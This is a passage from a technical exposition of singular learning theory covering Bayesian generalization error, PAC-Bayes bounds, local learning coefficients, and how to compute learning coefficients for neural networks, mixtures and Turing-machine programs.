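BIC has another problem in singular models, because it uses the likelihood at ŵ while the theorem uses the likelihood at w₀. The two log likelihoods differ by a bounded random amount. In a regular model that contains the truth, the mean of this difference approaches d/2. In a singular model, the difference can be much larger because it involves the maximum of a Gaussian process over the whole optimal set. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* therefore advises against replacing w₀ with ŵ in singular models.

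### The expected generalization error

Write p(x|X₁, …, Xₙ) for the posterior average of p(x|w). The generalization error Gₙ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this predictive density from the truth. Multiplying the posterior by p(Xₙ₊₁|w) and integrating adds one factor to the integral in the marginal likelihood, so the predictive density at the next data point is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods. If Fₙ is the free energy of the first n points, then

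−log p(Xₙ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ.

Now suppose the truth is in the model, and let F*ₙ = Fₙ + Σ log q(Xᵢ) be the free energy minus its value at the truth. Subtracting −log q(Xₙ₊₁) from both sides and averaging over all the data gives

E[Gₙ] = E[F*ₙ₊₁] − E[F*ₙ].

The expected generalization error is therefore the expected increase of F* when we add one observation. Since F* grows like λ log n, this suggests an error of

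λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

The log log n term would subtract about (m−1)/(n log n). For λ = 1/2 and m = 2, that would be a 22% correction at n = 10,000.

For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, a flat prior on the whole line lets us calculate the generalization error exactly, although this prior does not integrate to one. The predictive density is normal, centered at the sample mean, with variance 1 + 1/n. Its expected divergence from the truth is ½ log(1 + 1/n), the amount by which ½ log n grows when n increases by one.

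In general, though, we cannot subtract two asymptotic expansions and expect the result to be accurate to order 1/n. The theorem on F says that the mean of Rₙ converges, but not how smoothly. If this mean contained a term (−1)ⁿ/√n, it would still converge, yet its successive differences would be about 2/√n in size, far larger than λ/n. What we can safely do is add up the identity from 0 to n − 1:

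E[G₀] + E[G₁] + … + E[Gₙ₋₁] = E[F*ₙ].

The total error over the first n predictions thus grows like λ log n. The sum of c/k over k up to n grows like c log n, so if n E[Gₙ] has a limit, the limit must be λ. We still need to prove that the limit exists.

Watanabe therefore stated a separate theorem in his 2006 paper. It says that nGₙ converges in distribution to a random variable, and that

n E[Gₙ] → λ.

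The theorem requires the conditions for the free energy and a stronger condition on the tails of the log ratio. Let M(x) be the supremum of |log( q(x)/p(x|w) )| over w in a complex neighborhood of the prior's support. The average of M² exp(γM²) under the true distribution must be finite for some γ > 0.

This condition holds for regression with normal noise of known variance and a bounded regression function, because M then grows only linearly in the response. It fails for a normal distribution with unknown variance, where M grows like x², so exp(γM²) grows like the exponential of a multiple of x⁴ and its average under a normal distribution is infinite. That model is regular and its error is still about d/(2n), so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For regression problems, *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) uses finite powers instead of exponentials. Its theorem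 on the errors assumes s ≥ 8, and its theorem on estimating the generalization error from data assumes s ≥ 12.

The 2022 review by Watanabe also derives the value λ/n directly from the posterior, without subtracting free energies. Without noise, s = nK has a posterior density proportional to s^(λ−1) e^(−s) when m = 1, and approximately so when m is larger. The mean of this density is λ, so the average divergence of a parameter drawn from the posterior is about λ/n. With noise, the posterior also gives more weight to parameters that fit accidental features of the sample, and the average rises to (λ + ν)/n. The constant ν is the singular fluctuation, half the limiting mean of n times the posterior variance of the log likelihood of one data point. But the Bayesian prediction averages the densities instead of choosing one parameter, which lowers the expected error by ν/n, back to λ/n.

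In the normal example, λ and ν are both 1/2. A single parameter drawn from the posterior has an expected divergence of about 1/n, twice the expected error of the Bayesian prediction. The Bayesian error Gₙ varies from sample to sample, and nGₙ is close to g²/2, which has mean 1/2.

The cancellation depends on using the ordinary posterior. Some methods raise the likelihood to a power β, known as the inverse temperature, before multiplying it by the prior. The formula that Yamada and Watanabe quote for this case is

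E[Gₙ] ≈ (1/n) · ( (λ − ν)/β + ν ),

where ν may depend on β. It reduces to λ/n when β = 1 or λ = ν. In other cases the zeta function alone does not determine the error.

### A bound for finite samples

The theorems so far hold as n goes to infinity and give no guarantee at a particular n. Wang and Yang (2026) prove a guarantee for finite n in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the average risk under a distribution over parameters, with a stated probability.

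Their result covers general loss functions. Let R(w) be the expected loss at w minus the smallest expected loss, and let Rₙ(w) now be the average loss at w over the n data points. The Gibbs posterior has a density proportional to exp(−ωnRₙ(w)) φ(w), where the learning rate ω > 0 sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. The function R replaces K in the zeta function that defines λ and m.

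The main assumption concerns the excess loss ℓ, which is the loss at w minus the loss at an optimal parameter, for one data point. There must be constants L and b such that

E[ exp(u(ℓ − R)) ] ≤ exp(u² L R/2) whenever |u| ≤ 1/(2b).

So the fluctuations of the loss must shrink as R does, much as in the condition on f² above, and their tails must be light. Wang and Yang verify this for squared loss when the predictions are bounded and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They also verify it for logistic loss near the optimum when the predictions are bounded and the label probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

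Their theorem then states that for every ω below both 2/L and 1/(2b), with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior average of R is at most

2/( (1 − ωL/2) ω n ) · [ λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C ],

where C does not depend on n. The proof removes the sampling noise before any singularity theory enters. It bounds the average risk in terms of −log ∫ exp(−cnR) φ dw, with c = ω(1 + ωL/2)/2, which is the deterministic integral Z with R for K and cn for n. As a result, there is no random remainder like the one in Watanabe's expansion of F.

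The bound is weaker than the asymptotic theory in several ways. It decreases like (log n)/n, whereas the average divergence under the posterior in Watanabe's theory decreases like 1/n. Its constants are also large. For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and unit noise variance, Wang and Yang's formula gives L = 36, so the best choice of ω is 1/36 and the leading term is 144 λ (log n)/n. The ordinary posterior for normal noise of variance σ² corresponds to ω = 1/(2σ²), but their constants always require a smaller ω, so the theorem with these constants applies to posteriors that give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

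Wang and Yang present the bound as suitable for models with more parameters than data points. For networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, they use an upper bound on λ equal to half the number of parameters in the smaller network that generated the data. This upper bound does not grow with the size of the fitted network, but C can, even though C does not depend on n.

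In their matrix completion example, the task is to recover a d₁ × d₂ matrix from some of its entries by writing it as a product of a d₁ × H and an H × d₂ matrix. With d₁ = 1,000, d₂ = 20, H = 5 and a true matrix of rank 1, their formula gives λ = 547.5, compared with 2,550 for half the number of parameters. However, their estimate of the constant in the bound is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) = 25,500, times a logarithm. The bound is therefore informative only when n exceeds this estimate, which is already larger than the number of parameters, 5,100.

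### Other ways of fitting a model

These results concern averages over a posterior, and maximum likelihood can behave differently even for the same model and true distribution. In the tanh network with true mean 0, fitting the output weight a for a fixed b gives an error of about g_b²/(2n), where g_b has a standard normal distribution. Maximum likelihood also fits b, and the value that fits the sample best is the one with the largest g_b². The expected error is therefore larger than the Bayesian value λ/n, which is 1/(2n) here. Watanabe gives the general form, which replaces λ with half the maximum of the squared Gaussian process over the optimal set. Yamada and Watanabe note that maximum likelihood gives a far smaller training error and a far larger generalization error in singular models than in regular ones.

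Variational Bayes approximates the posterior with a product of independent distributions. According to Watanabe, its free energy in singular models has a different coefficient of log n from that of the exact posterior.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, produces a single parameter that depends on the starting point, step size and stopping time. The definition of ζ(z) includes none of these, and the theorems do not imply that a network trained this way has an error of λ/n. The theorems also assume a fixed model as n goes to infinity. They do not establish whether n is large enough for λ log n to dominate the bounded terms when a network has more parameters than data points.

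## How does the learning coefficient depend on the neighbourhood of a parameter?

A trained network is a single point in parameter space, while λ and m describe the whole region W. But the poles of the zeta function come only from the part of the integral near W₀, so we can ask which optimal parameters produce the largest pole. Answering this also lets us define a learning coefficient for a single parameter.

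### Local pairs

Let P be a point of W₀ and U a small neighborhood of P in W. The local zeta function at P is

ζ_P(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

with the integral over U instead of W. Write −λ_P for its largest pole and m_P for the order of that pole.

The pair (λ_P, m_P) is the same for every small enough neighborhood U of P. Lin proves this by resolving K near P. Because the resolution map ρ is proper, finitely many charts, centered at points that ρ maps to P, cover all the points that ρ maps close to P. The exponents at the centers determine the pair. Shrinking U further doesn't change the pair, because a smaller neighborhood still contains the images of all points close enough to the centers. If the prior is positive at P, the pair depends only on K and the shape of W near P.

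Now cover W with finitely many such neighborhoods U₁, …, U_N, centered at P₁, …, P_N. As with the charts of a resolution, split the integral with smooth non-negative functions σ₁, …, σ_N that add up to 1 on W (a partition of unity), where σᵢ is zero outside Uᵢ and positive at Pᵢ:

ζ(z) = Σ ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) σᵢ(w) dw.

Since σᵢ is positive at Pᵢ, the i-th term has the same pair (λᵢ, mᵢ) as Pᵢ. Near its largest pole it behaves like Aᵢ/(z + λᵢ)^(mᵢ), with Aᵢ > 0. (If K is positive at Pᵢ, the term has no poles and we can ignore it.)

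Let λ be the smallest of the λᵢ, and let m be the largest order among the terms with λᵢ = λ. The coefficient of 1/(z + λ)^m in ζ is the sum of the Aᵢ over the terms with λᵢ = λ and order m. These Aᵢ are all positive, so their sum is not zero, and ζ has a pole of order m at −λ and none to the right of it. We can add a neighborhood of any other point to the cover without changing ζ, so no point of W has a smaller λ_P, or the same λ_P with a larger m_P.

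The global pair (λ, m) is therefore the local pair with the smallest λ and, if several share that λ, the largest m. The near-optimal volume scales as t^λ (log(1/t))^(m−1), which is largest for this pair when t is small.

Adding local zeta functions does not add the orders of their poles. Two terms 1/(z + λ) sum to 2/(z + λ), whose pole still has order 1. For example, the tanh network whose true mean is tanh(x) has two optimal parameters, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with λ = 1 and a pole of order 1. If the prior has the same value at both, the second parameter doubles A and the near-optimal volume, which lowers the free energy by log 2 but does not change the coefficient of log n.

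### Where the minimum occurs

For K = a²b², take an optimal point away from the crossing, such as (a₀, 0) with a₀ ≠ 0. Near it, a² is a positive factor, so K behaves like b² and the local pair is (1/2, 1). At the origin the pair is (1/2, 2). We can see the origin take over the leading term by cutting up the unit square. The small square where a and b are both less than ε contributes

ε^(4z+2)/(2z + 1)²,

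and each of the two strips along the axes contributes

ε^(2z+1) (1 − ε^(2z+1))/(2z + 1)².

The factor 1 − ε^(2z+1) is zero at z = −1/2, so the strips have only a pole of order 1 there. The coefficient of 1/(z + 1/2)² is 1/4, and it comes entirely from the small square, however small ε is.

The same thing happens to the near-optimal volume, though slowly. With ε = 0.1, the small square contains 18% of V(t) at t = 10⁻⁴ and 69% at t = 10⁻¹². The logarithm in V(t) comes from the arms, which begin at a distance of about t^(1/4) from the origin and add about the same area each time that distance doubles. As t shrinks, the arms begin closer to the origin, so most of these doublings occur inside any fixed neighborhood of the crossing.

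For K = (y² − x³)², λ is 5/12 at the cusp of the curve y² = x³ and 1/2 at its smooth points. The volume near the rest of the curve, as a fraction of the volume near the cusp, shrinks like t^(1/12), so t has to become 10¹² times smaller for this fraction to fall by a factor of ten.

In both examples the special point comes first in the order. No optimal point close to a given P can have a pair that comes before P's, because a small neighborhood of P contains small neighborhoods of all the optimal points close to it. Finding the minimum over the whole of W₀ is harder. Lin conjectures a relation between the local pairs and the order to which K vanishes, meaning the lowest degree in its Taylor series. He infers that the minimum must occur where K vanishes to the highest order.

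That inference can fail when W₀ has separate pieces. Suppose a normal distribution has mean |w|²(w₁ − 1), where w has three coordinates, each between −2 and 2, and the true mean is 0. Near the origin K behaves like |w|⁴, so it vanishes to order 4 and the local λ is 3/4. On the plane w₁ = 1, K vanishes only to order 2, but the local λ is smaller, at 1/2. The plane therefore determines the global λ.

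### Priors and boundaries

A prior that vanishes at P reduces the contribution of P's neighborhood, and this can change λ_P, m_P or both. With K = a²b² and a prior proportional to a² + b², which is zero only at the crossing, the zeta function on the unit square is a constant times

1/((2z + 1)(2z + 3)).

The largest pole is still −1/2, but its order has dropped from 2 to 1. For the cusp, a prior proportional to x² + y² adds at least four powers of r to the integrand in the coordinates x = r² cos θ, y = r³ sin θ. The factor 1/(12z + 5) therefore becomes 1/(12z + 9), which moves its pole from −5/12 to −3/4. The smooth points of the curve now determine the pair, which is (1/2, 1).

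The boundary of W can also affect λ_P. If P lies on the boundary, the integral covers only part of a neighborhood of P in d-dimensional space. Since the integrand is never negative, this restriction cannot increase the near-optimal volume, so λ_P is at least as large as it would be without the boundary. An ordinary corner often changes only the constant factor in this volume and leaves λ_P the same. For example, K = x² + y² has λ = 1 on both the whole plane and the quadrant x, y ≥ 0.

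A sharper boundary can change λ. Take the same K on the region where |y| ≤ x² and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which narrows to a thorn at the origin. There y² is at most x², so K lies between x² and 2x². The width of the region at x is 2x², so up to bounded factors,

ζ(z) ≈ ∫₀¹ x^(2z) · 2x² dx = 2/(2z + 3),

and λ at the origin rises from 1 to 3/2. The regular value d/2 is only 1 here, so the rule that λ is at most d/2 for a positive prior needs an optimal point in the interior of W, or at least a boundary without thorns. With |y| ≤ x^k instead, λ is (k + 1)/2, which can be as large as we like.

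The position of a boundary can matter even when its shape does not. Lin integrates powers of xy² over two triangles that together make up a small square:

| Region | Zeta function | λ at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ ε | ε^(3z+2)/((z + 1)(3z + 2)) | 2/3 |
| 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ ε | ε^(3z+2)/((2z + 1)(3z + 2)) | 1/2 |

The function is flattest along the line y = 0, which is an edge of the second triangle but touches the first only at the origin. Lin points out that such effects matter in model selection because the parameter space of a simple model often lies in the boundary of a more complex one. For example, a mixture of two distributions reduces to a single distribution when one of the weights is 0.

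### The local learning coefficient

So far P has been an optimal parameter, but training may end at a parameter w* that is only a local minimum of the expected loss L. On a small ball around w*, the difference L(w) − L(w*) is never negative, so we can use it in place of K. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is minus the largest pole of the resulting zeta function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduced this quantity to measure the complexity of trained networks. Muta and Imaizumi define it as the limit of these values as the ball shrinks.

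To see what λ(w*) means for Bayesian learning, restrict the marginal likelihood to a neighborhood U of w* and let F(U) be minus its logarithm. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, use the expansion

F(U) = n Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n + smaller terms,

where Lₙ is the average loss on the data and the smaller terms grow no faster than log log n. As with the global formula, it needs a condition on the fluctuations of the log ratio, which can fail when w* does not give the true distribution. The posterior probability of U is proportional to exp(−F(U)). If two parameters give the same predictions, the one with the smaller λ has more posterior mass around it for large n, by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ.

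If the losses differ, which term matters more depends on n. Suppose w₁ has an expected loss 0.01 higher than w₂, but a local learning coefficient 5 lower. Ignoring the smaller terms, the neighborhood of w₁ has more posterior mass as long as 0.01n < 5 log n, which holds up to about n = 4,170. After that, the better fit of w₂ outweighs its complexity. The crossover varies from sample to sample because Lₙ does. If w₂ is the truth and the noise is normal, the difference in total loss has a standard deviation of about 9 at this n, which can move the crossover by roughly 1,000 data points.

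Murfet and Troiani note that a wrong solution can dominate in this way for small and moderate n. They also warn that lower-order terms may matter a lot in practice, so a comparison based on λ alone is only a first approximation.

### What the derivatives at a point determine

The second derivatives of K at w* do not determine λ(w*), but they restrict it. Suppose w* is an interior point, K has d parameters and its matrix of second derivatives has rank r. Muta and Imaizumi use the splitting lemma from singularity theory. It provides local coordinates u = (u₁, …, u_r) and v = (v₁, …, v_(d−r)), centered at w*, in which

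K = |u|² + R(v),

where R is never negative and has no terms of degree 1 or 2. Since K ≥ |u|², the near-optimal volume is at most a constant times t^(r/2), so λ is at least r/2. There is an upper bound too. R cannot have a lowest-degree part of degree 3, since it would then change sign, so R is at most a constant times |v|⁴. The parameters with |u| less than about √t and |v| less than about t^(1/4) are therefore near-optimal, and

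r/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi prove the lower bound. Graziani applies the upper bound from Lin's work to neural networks. At the crossing point of the tanh model, where d = 2 and r = 0, λ equals the upper bound of 1/2.

Muta and Imaizumi also work out an example in which λ differs between optimal points. The model is y = UVx, where U is a 10 × 2 matrix and V is a 2 × 3 matrix, so it has 26 parameters. The true matrix has rank 1. Near the three optimal points they study, K behaves like a sum of 12 squares plus |u|²|v|², where u has nine coordinates and v has two.

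| Optimal point | Values of u and v | Rank of second derivatives | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | u ≠ 0, v = 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Second | u = 0, v ≠ 0 | 21 | 21/2 |
| Third | u = 0, v = 0 | 12 | 7 |

At the first point, |u|² is a positive factor, so the two coordinates of v add two more squares, and λ = 14/2. At the second, the nine coordinates of u add nine squares. At the third, |u|²|v|² has degree 4 and does not affect the rank, but it adds 1 to λ. The lower bound r/2 is therefore exact at the first two points and too low by 1 at the third.

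From the lower bound, Muta and Imaizumi derive a guarantee for parameters that any training method may have produced, not only for Bayesian averages. It applies when the model can reach the smallest possible loss and the loss satisfies a condition on its gradients. Let w₀ be an optimal parameter. With high probability, every parameter within a distance δ of w₀ has an expected loss of at most its average loss on the data plus

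96 √(2λ(w₀)LB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here B bounds the loss near w₀, L and C are constants that depend on the model, and the margin η can be smaller when n is larger. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly in the bound. Still, the result is weak evidence that λ controls generalization. The proof first obtains the bound with the rank r and then replaces r by 2λ, which is at least as large, so the rank gives a bound that is at least as tight. The term Cδ² does not shrink as n grows. The constant 96 is also large. With λ = 7 and L = B = 1, the square-root term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until n passes 129,000.

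### Upper bounds from smooth points of the optimal set

Since λ is a minimum over W₀, the value at any one optimal point is an upper bound for it. Points where W₀ is smooth are usually the easiest to analyze, and most points of W₀ are of this kind. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives a formula for many of them. Suppose that W₀ near P is a smooth piece of dimension d − d₁, so that d₁ coordinates measure the deviation from it. Let r again be the rank of the Fisher matrix at P. In r of the d₁ directions, the log ratio of the densities changes at first order. If it changes only at order k in the others, then

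λ_P = ½ (r + (d₁ − r)/k), with m_P = 1.

Each first-order direction adds ½ to the learning coefficient, and each of the others adds 1/(2k), because K behaves like the square of the log ratio. The formula requires the order-k change in every remaining direction to be linearly independent, as a function of the data, of the r first-order changes, because otherwise the two kinds of change could cancel. The result is at most d₁/2, the bound obtained earlier from a tube around W₀.

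Kurumadani's example is a mixture of two binomial distributions, each counting the successes in two trials. The two success probabilities and the mixing weight are free, and the true distribution is a single binomial with success probability 1/2. If both success probabilities are 1/2, the mixing weight has no effect, so W₀ contains a line. At the point on this line where the weights are equal, d₁ = 2, r = 1 and k = 2, which gives λ_P = 3/4. This is less than the tube bound, which is 1, and less than half the number of parameters, which is 3/2.

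In this case the upper bound is exact. The formula doesn't apply at the end of the line, where one component has weight τ = 0, because that component's success probability is then arbitrary and W₀ has a second branch. If θ is the deviation of this success probability from 1/2 and s is the deviation of the overall mean, then K is comparable to s² + τ²θ⁴ near this endpoint. The condition K < t restricts s to a width of about √t and the pair (τ, θ) to an area of about t^(1/4), so λ_P is again 3/4. The other points of the second branch have λ_P = 1.

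Kurumadani's *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) shows that the formula also covers isolated optimal points, where d₁ = d. Fixing the mixing weight at 1/2 in the binomial example leaves two parameters and an isolated optimal point, where λ is 3/4 as before. Smooth points do not always give the exact value of λ, as the cusp shows.

### Singular functions in polynomial networks

Graziani studies networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power, so the network computes a polynomial. In the statistical model, the data are the coefficients of this polynomial plus normal noise. The polynomials that a given architecture can compute form a set that may cross itself or have sharp points. Graziani proves that λ need not be smaller when the true polynomial is at one of these singular points.

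Different weights can give the same polynomial. If a hidden unit computes a k-th power, multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c^k leaves the polynomial unchanged. Let d now be the number of parameters minus the dimension of these symmetries. Graziani calls a parameter good if the polynomial changes at first order in all d remaining directions, and calls the set of all parameters that compute the true polynomial the fibre of that polynomial.

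If every real parameter of the fibre in W is good, and at least one lies in the interior of W, then λ = d/2 and m = 1. Near a good parameter, K is comparable to x₁² + … + x_d² in suitable coordinates, so the local pair is (d/2, 1). A boundary cannot lower λ, so the minimum over the fibre is the same pair. Now suppose that at some interior parameter the polynomial changes at first order in only r < d of these directions. If the parameter is also full, which ensures that every symmetry changes the weights, then λ ≤ (d + r)/4 < d/2.

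Two curves in the plane show how self-crossings and cusps affect λ differently. Suppose a two-dimensional normal distribution has mean (s² − 1, s³ − s), where s is the only parameter. This curve passes through the origin at s = 1 and s = −1, with nonzero speed each time. If the true mean is the origin, both optimal parameters have the pair (1/2, 1), so λ is the same as for any other point on the curve. If the mean is (s², s³) instead, the curve has a cusp at the origin, where its speed is zero. Then K = ½(s⁴ + s⁶) and λ = 1/4, which matches (d + r)/4 for d = 1 and r = 0. A self-crossing comes from two separate regions of parameter space, and since λ is a minimum of local values, it cannot depend on how their images meet. In one of Graziani's network examples with d = 8, the fibre of a singular polynomial consists of three families of good parameters, and the pair is (4, 1).

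Conversely, λ can be smaller at a point where the set of polynomials is smooth. A network with one input and one hidden unit computes b·a^k x^k, and these polynomials form a straight line. λ is 1/2 when the true polynomial is nonzero, but 1/(2k) when it is zero, because the hidden unit has no effect at a = 0 and K behaves like a^(2k) near a = 0.

The condition on the fibre must also cover points on the boundary of W. Rescaling can make weights arbitrarily large, so every fibre reaches the boundary of a compact region. If the only parameters that are not good lie on the boundary, λ depends on the boundary's shape, as in Lin's example.

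### Programs as parameters

Murfet and Troiani apply local learning coefficients to computer programs in the form of Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a finite table specifies the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. To make the parameter space continuous, they replace each entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries. A second machine simulates the program for a fixed number of steps, drawing a new sample each time it reads an entry. An ordinary program is a corner of the parameter space, and moving away from the corner adds random errors in reading the table.

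The learning problem is to infer a program from examples of inputs and correct outputs. If w lists the error probabilities around a correct program, the divergence K(w) is comparable to

H(w) = the average over inputs of (the probability of a wrong output)².

For K to be comparable to H, the model and the true distribution must both include a small fixed chance of a random output.

Two correct programs always give the same outputs, but errors may affect them differently, so their values of λ can differ. Suppose we allow only d_J of the possible errors, and the program's output is still correct whenever at most C of them occur. A wrong output then takes at least C + 1 errors, and its probability is at most a constant times |w|^(C+1). Hence H is at most a constant times |w|^(2C+2), and

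λ ≤ d_J/(2(C + 1)).

In this setting, a program that tolerates errors is simpler in the Bayesian sense, even if its table is no shorter. The bound assumes that the model includes only the allowed errors. If every kind of error is possible, no program can satisfy the condition with C ≥ 1, because a single error in the last step can always change the final state.

The main example in *Programs as Singularities* is a program that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table allows 30 kinds of error. When the program runs for two steps on the six strings of length one or two, a single error of any of 24 kinds leaves the output correct. If the model includes only those 24 kinds, λ is at most 24/4 = 6, half the regular value of 12.

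The same reasoning gives a bound for the full model. The remaining six kinds of error can affect the output on their own, so their probabilities enter H at second order and each contributes ½ to the bound. The bound is therefore 24/4 + 6/2 = 9, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters.

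## When can the Kullback–Leibler divergence be replaced by a simpler function or an ideal?

Several calculations so far have replaced K with a simpler function. In the tanh model, for instance, a²b² could replace (a²/2) ∫ tanh²(bx) r(x) dx because each is at most a constant times the other. Functions related this way have the same λ and m, and the replacement often turns a problem about logarithms and integrals into one about polynomials.

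### The comparison rule

Let f be an analytic function with

c₁ f ≤ K ≤ c₂ f

on a neighborhood of W₀, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. We then call K and f comparable, and they have the same λ and the same m.

To prove this, write ζ_f for the zeta function of f and restrict both integrals to the neighborhood, since the rest of W contributes no poles. For real z < 0, raising to the power z reverses the inequalities, so

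c₂^z ζ_f(z) ≤ ζ(z) ≤ c₁^z ζ_f(z)

wherever the integrals converge. If one integral is finite, so is the other. Convergence therefore fails at the same point, and both functions have −λ as their largest pole. Now multiply all three terms by (z + λ)^m and let z decrease to −λ. The middle term goes to a positive number A, so (z + λ)^m ζ_f(z) stays between two positive constants. The pole of ζ_f at −λ must therefore have order m too.

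If we know only the lower bound K ≥ c₁f, we can conclude only that λ for K is at least as large as λ for f.

The rule does not preserve the constant A, which can change by a factor between c₂^(−λ) and c₁^(−λ). This shifts the free energy by a bounded amount. The smaller poles can also change. For example, on [0, 1], K = w²(1 + w) lies between w² and 2w². The zeta function of w² has only the pole −1/2, and its near-optimal volume is √t. The zeta function of K has an additional pole at −1, with residue −1/2, which comes from the zw term in the Taylor series of (1 + w)^z. The volume for K is therefore √t − t/2 plus smaller terms.

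The two lists of candidate poles agree. Suppose a resolution turns f into a positive factor times a monomial. In the new coordinates, K is at most a constant times this monomial, so its Taylor series is divisible by the monomial. The quotient is at least a positive constant, so the same resolution puts K in normal crossing form with the same exponents. The limit theorems for real data require this form for K itself, and Lin proves that working only with the simpler functions is enough to obtain it.

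### Sums of squares

Consider a model with finitely many outcomes, where outcome i has true probability qᵢ > 0 and model probability pᵢ(w). With tᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ, the divergence is K = −Σ qᵢ log tᵢ. The pᵢ and the qᵢ both add up to 1, so Σ qᵢ(tᵢ − 1) = 0. Adding this zero to K gives

K = Σ qᵢ (tᵢ − 1 − log tᵢ).

The function t − 1 − log t has its minimum, 0, at t = 1, and its second derivative there is 1. Near t = 1 it therefore lies between two positive multiples of (t − 1)², and K is comparable to

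Σ (pᵢ(w) − qᵢ)².

The logarithms have gone. In many models the pᵢ are polynomials in w, so the sum is a polynomial too.

For regression with normal noise of variance σ², K is already an average of squares. If the mean function is μ(x, w) and the true one is μ(x, w*), then

K = (1/(2σ²)) ∫ |μ(x, w) − μ(x, w*)|² r(x) dx.

The integral involves one square for each x, but finitely many squares are often enough. Suppose the difference of the means is a polynomial in x with coefficients h₁(w), …, h_k(w). The integral is then a quadratic form in these coefficients. If r is positive on some open set, this form is positive definite, because a nonzero polynomial cannot vanish on an open set. K is therefore comparable to h₁² + … + h_k².

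The same idea covers models that Lin calls regularly parametrized, in which w determines the parameters u of a regular model, such as the means and covariances of a multivariate normal distribution. When u(w) is near its true value u*, K is comparable to the sum of the squares of uᵢ(w) − uᵢ*.

### From sums of squares to ideals

The same ideal can have different generators. Suppose f₁, …, f_k generate it, and so do g₁, …, g_l. Each g_j is then a combination h₁f₁ + … + h_kf_k with analytic coefficients, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

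g_j² ≤ (h₁² + … + h_k²)(f₁² + … + f_k²).

The coefficients are bounded because W is compact, so adding over j bounds the sum of the g_j² by a constant times the sum of the fᵢ². Exchanging the fᵢ and g_j in this argument gives the reverse bound, so the two sums are comparable.

The threshold of the ideal comes from the integral of (f₁² + … + f_k²)^(z/2), and by the comparison rule it does not depend on the choice of generators. It follows that if K is comparable to f₁² + … + f_k², the ideal has threshold 2λ and order m, which Lin states as a theorem. For a finite discrete model with every qᵢ positive, the generators are the differences pᵢ − qᵢ.

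Lin also gives two rules for combining functions of separate parameters when the prior is a product. If K = K₁(x) + K₂(y), the integral of exp(−nK) is the product of the integrals for K₁ and K₂, so the pair is (λ₁ + λ₂, m₁ + m₂ − 1). If K = K₁(x)K₂(y), the zeta function is the product of the zeta functions of K₁ and K₂, so the pair is the one with the smaller λ, or (λ₁, m₁ + m₂) if λ₁ = λ₂.

The freedom to choose generators shortens many calculations. Take again the mixture of two binomial distributions with two trials each, where the truth is a single binomial with success probability 1/2. Let the model's success probabilities be 1/2 + α and 1/2 + β, with weights τ and 1 − τ, and put

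s = τα + (1 − τ)β, v = τα² + (1 − τ)β².

The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 successes differ from the true ones by v − s, −2v and v + s. These three functions generate the same ideal as s and v. For τ < 1 we can use s as a coordinate instead of β, and v then equals τα²/(1 − τ) plus a multiple of s. So s and τα² generate this ideal too, and K is comparable to s² + τ²α⁴, the form that gave λ = 3/4 earlier. The rule for sums gives m = 1.

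### Tanh networks

The Taylor series of a·tanh(bx) in x has coefficients ab, −ab³/3, 2ab⁵/15 and so on. All are multiples of ab, so they generate the ideal (ab). On the unit square, the integral of (ab)^z is 1/(z + 1)², so the threshold of the ideal is 1 with order 2. Lin's theorem then gives (λ, m) = (1/2, 2), as before.

With H hidden units and true mean 0, the mean function is the sum of the terms aᵢ tanh(bᵢx). Its Taylor coefficients are nonzero constants times

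gₙ = a₁b₁^(2n+1) + … + a_H b_H^(2n+1), n = 0, 1, 2, …

The first H of these generate the ideal. The squares b₁², …, b_H² are the roots of a polynomial of degree H, so every later gₙ is a combination of the H before it.

For two units with mean a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), the generators are ab + cd and ab³ + cd³. Subtracting b² times the first from the second leaves cd(d² − b²). We can now estimate the near-optimal volume. Suppose b and d are both of size about ε. The first generator confines (a, c) to a strip of width about √t/ε. The new second generator limits the length of the strip to about √t/ε³, or to 1 if that is smaller. Since b and d range over an area of about ε², the volume is about

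ε√t · min(1, √t/ε³).

This is largest at ε = t^(1/6), where it equals t^(2/3). So λ = 2/3, the value that Watanabe found by resolution.

Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, obtained λ for networks of this kind with one input and any number of hidden and output units. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, also gives the order. For one output and true mean 0, the formula reduces to

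λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2),

where k is the largest whole number with k² ≤ H. The order is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. When H is a perfect square, λ is simply √H/2. A network with 100 hidden units has 200 parameters, so the regular value would be 100, but λ is only 5.

### Splitting off the regular directions

Near an optimal point in the interior of W, K is a sum of r squares plus a function R of the other coordinates, by the splitting lemma from the previous section. If K is comparable to f₁² + … + f_k², we can find R, up to bounded factors, from the ideal generated by the fᵢ. Here r is the rank of the matrix of first derivatives of the fᵢ at the point, and r of these functions can serve as coordinates x₁, …, x_r, with y denoting the others. Each remaining fᵢ(x, y) differs from fᵢ(0, y) by a combination of the x's, which lies in the ideal, so we can replace fᵢ(x, y) by fᵢ(0,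 y) and take R to be the sum of their squares.

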